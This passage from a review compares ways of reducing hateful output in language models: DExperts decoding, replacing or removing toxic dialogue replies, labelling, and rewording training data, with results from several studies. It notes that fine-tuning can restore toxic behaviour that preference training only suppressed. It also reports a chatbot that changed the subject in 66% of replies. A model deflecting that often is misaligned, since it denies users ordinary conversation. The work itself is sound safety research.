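Steering and preference training change what a model writes, but the model may still be able to write hateful text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes earlier work by Lee and colleagues, who found that a common form of preference training taught a model to bypass the parts that produce toxic text but left those parts in place. That may be enough for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, but if it publishes the model for download, other people can fine-tune it until the toxic behaviour returns.

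Later methods are attractive because they can make a model less toxic with little harm to its other abilities. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) trained two existing models to be less toxic and then gave them a maths test. One model's score fell from 86% to 85%, and the other's rose from 85% to 86%.

Surana and colleagues replicated a method called DExperts, which leaves the main model unchanged and corrects it as it writes. It uses two extra models, an "expert" fine-tuned on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the new probability of each possible next token is

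log P = log P(main) + α · (log P(expert) − log P(anti-expert)).

The researchers set α to 1.5. If the anti-expert assigns a word ten times the probability that the expert does, the correction divides the word's probability by 10^1.5, or about 32, relative to a word to which both models assign equal probability.

This reduced the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.2% to zero. On ToxiGen, which consists mostly of implicit hate, 1.5% were still toxic. The remaining problems included stereotypes presented as facts and compliments that implied an insult. Surana and colleagues attribute these failures to the anti-expert, which had learned mainly from openly toxic comments. So this method also depends on someone finding examples of implicit hate first.

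The 98.5% safety rate is probably too high, because Perspective often misses implicit hate. The researchers also didn't report how GPT-2 did on ToxiGen without DExperts, so it isn't clear how much the correction helped there. DExperts slowed the model down tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 seconds per continuation. Like the 4chan experiment, this test used web text and a small model.

### Remove, label or rewrite

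A developer who finds a hateful reply in a dialogue corpus can remove it, keep it with a label, or write a better reply to the same turn. Cheruvu and colleagues compared removal and rewriting on their mixture, using the Llama 2 detector for both. They tried one stock reply, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", followed by thanks for sharing, and tailored replies written by a language model. The table gives the share of toxic remarks that received a toxic reply:

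| Chatbot | Polite data only | Mixture, untreated | Flagged replies removed | Replaced with stock reply | Replaced with tailored reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 13.1% | 69.9% | 42.6% | 0% | 0.1% |
| BART | 10.0% | 79.8% | 52.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 13.1% | 59.6% | 44.1% | 6.5% | 7.6% |

Replacing replies worked far better than removing them, even though the detector missed the same examples in both cases. This is probably because replacement gives the model good examples to set against the bad ones. The mixture contained 2,200 toxic examples. If the detector found 85% of them, removal would leave 330 replies to the kind of turn found in those examples, nearly all bad, while replacement would leave the same 330 alongside 1,870 good ones.

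The advantage is probably smaller in a real corpus, where some people already object to prejudice and a careful filter would keep their replies. A poor detector also weakens the method. When the researchers used OpenAI's classifier, Llama 2 still gave toxic replies to 14.4% of toxic remarks after training with the stock reply and 19.5% after training with tailored ones. Additional preference training, which favoured the new replies over the toxic originals, brought most of the toxic reply rates below those from training on polite data alone.

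Xu and colleagues tried all three policies on chatbots trained on Reddit. To test labelling, they marked each training example as safe or unsafe and then always asked the chatbot for a safe reply. This lowered the share of flagged replies in Reddit threads from 10.0% to 8.0%. When they instead replaced unsafe replies with a suggestion to change the subject, the share fell to 0.9%, but the chatbot changed the subject in 66% of its replies in those threads, far more often than needed. In a separate test on smaller models, removal also made a chatbot safer, but replacing half of the flagged replies and removing the rest made it safer still.

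Labels have a weakness that these figures don't capture. If a classifier misses a polite stereotype, the developer labels it safe, and the chatbot learns that such remarks are suitable when someone asks for a safe reply. Labels did better in one test on web text. Li and colleagues tried two ways of attaching toxicity labels to the pretraining data, which gave ToxiGen scores of 22.0 and 19.0, compared with 41.4 for their clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, though, the labels barely helped.

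The evidence therefore best supports replacing the reply when fine-tuning an assistant, and all of that evidence comes from dialogue data. Replacement makes less sense in a corpus for studying how people talk, because nobody said the new replies.

There is no comparable test of the three policies for pretraining on conversations. One related result on other documents also favours adding good examples. *Alignment Pretraining* found that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI improved models more than only filtering out discussion of misbehaving AI.

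Rewording the hateful text is less promising. Trhlik and colleagues had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences in their corpus politely while keeping the meaning. This reduced stereotyping much less than dropping the sentences did. They suspect the rewriting model added its own biases. The polite versions may also have kept the stereotypes, because the rewriting preserved meaning.

Rewording can also remove too much. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) lists words that disappeared when researchers rewrote a hate speech dataset. Many are swear words and slurs, but the list also includes "black", "gay" and "jews". Rewording may therefore leave a model with less text about these groups, as the C4 word list did.
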